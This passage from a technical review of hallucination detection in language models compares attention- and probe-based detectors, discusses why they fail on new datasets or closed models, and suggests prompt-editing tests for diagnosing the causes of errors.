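| RAUQ with input attention | Contradictory passages, whole answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Original RAUQ (0.709) | 0.722 |
| LEMON | RAGTruth, single tokens | Six models, each left out of training in turn | Token probability (0.598) | 0.694 |
| Mixture of probes | Natural Questions, whole answers | Llama-3-8B | Plain probe (0.702) | 0.746 |
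| Pathway reweighting | Natural Questions, whole answers | Llama-3-8B | Plain probe (0.702) | 0.791 |

### Where detectors fail

A detector's score can drop sharply on a new dataset even when the task stays the same. Matys and colleagues found that a probe on layer 24 scored 0.945 in cross-validation on Natural Questions but 0.717 on HotpotQA, another set of questions. More complex detectors don't solve this. When trained on Natural Questions and tested on CNN/DM, CHARM scored 0.641, behind Lookback Lens at 0.686. When trained on CNN/DM and tested on Natural Questions, CHARM led by 0.655 to 0.620. Anyone deploying a detector should therefore test it on labeled answers from the intended use.

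A respectable AUROC can also come with many false alarms. On Natural Questions, CHARM's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.403, which means that roughly 40% of the tokens it flagged were unsupported, averaged over different thresholds. This is better than flagging tokens at random, which would be right about 16% of the time, but too unreliable for deleting text automatically.

Lookback Lens and AggTruth, like ReDeEP, are not designed to flag an answer that faithfully copies a false passage, because such an answer is not a hallucination by their definition. Guided decoding could even make a false answer more likely by favouring the continuation that follows the false passage most closely.

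All of these detectors require access to the model's internals, which commercial services usually don't provide. A researcher could run an open model on the text a closed model wrote, as Chuang and colleagues ran the 13B model on the 7B model's answers. But this measures the open model's attention, and the closed model may have produced the answer differently. Sampling several answers or checking the text with an entailment model doesn't require access to the internals.

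Even with an open model, the attention matrices may be unavailable. Fast attention kernels such as FlashAttention combine the steps of the attention calculation without storing the full matrix. LEMON must therefore use a slower "eager" implementation, which returns the weights. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured a total slowdown of 6 to 8% for LLaMA-2-13B, but they tested only one example, and the slowdown could be larger for longer prompts. Some models also use sliding-window attention, in which certain layers attend only to the most recent tokens. Once the passage falls outside the window, those layers have no attention weights for it. Matys and colleagues therefore limited their inputs to 4,096 tokens.

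### Changing the prompt, the attention or the hidden states

The simplest intervention is to change the order of the prompt. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so putting the question before the passage would let the passage's hidden states depend on the question. But it would also block the route that Wang, Ren and colleagues describe, in which information from the passage passes through the question. Repeating the question after the passage allows both. Neither route guarantees a better answer, so each order needs testing on the model in use.

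Emphasising one segment takes attention from the others. Suppose a researcher doubles the passage's weights in the earlier worked example and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The passage's share rises from 0.30 to 0.46, while the question's falls from 0.20 to 0.15. If the answer depends on a detail in the question, such as a year, the reduced attention could cause a new error.

Which words to emphasise or play down also depends on the error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues corrected maths answers by increasing attention to an overlooked word, whereas FAITH improved both Llama 2 models' answers to false-premise questions by weakening the influence of the false item. Both methods required someone to know which words mattered.

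Steering changes the hidden states directly. Duan and colleagues give selected examples of what happens when they add their direction for correct answers. These examples show that steering can change an answer, but not how often it corrects one. A benchmark would need to count both wrong answers that become right and right answers that become wrong. It would also need to compare the results with those from a random direction of the same length, and check for answer length.

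*Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (Jeong, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective change. The method tracks how each token's hidden state moves from layer to layer, in the directions that separate the leading candidate word from its closest competitors. A small classifier uses these movements to detect hallucinations and find the token and layer where the movement was most unusual. The model then rewrites the answer from that token on, with the unusual movement shortened in that one layer. Jeong and colleagues report that this reduces hallucination. But a large movement could also be a late correction of an error, so the benchmark for steering should apply here too.

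### Choosing a measurement

The right measurement depends on the suspected cause of the error.

| Suspected cause | What to measure | Result that supports the suspicion | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passage | Change the key fact in the passage and see whether the answer follows. Check the original fact in an outside source. | The answer follows the passage, and the outside source contradicts it. | High attention to the passage says nothing about its truth. |
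| Ignored passage | Use AggTruth or Lookback Lens to flag answers. Then delete or mask every sentence that contains the fact. | The detector flags the answer, and the deletion hardly changes it. | A correct answer may also survive deletion because the model knows the fact. |
| Misleading question | Ask for the same fact in neutral wording, or replace the suspect item with a placeholder. | The answer changes to the correct one. | Someone has to guess which item is misleading. |
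| Missing knowledge | Sample several answers and compare their meanings. With an open model, also block the subject's name. | The answers disagree, and blocking the name changes little. | A model can repeat the same false answer because of a learned association. |

Every row except the second begins with a test that requires only editing the prompt and reading the answers. These tests are worth running first, even with an open model, because they take little effort and don't depend on a classifier trained on other data. If the answer stays the same in every test but still seems doubtful, a learned association may be responsible. Detectors that use the model's internals perform poorly on such errors, so the next step is to look the fact up.
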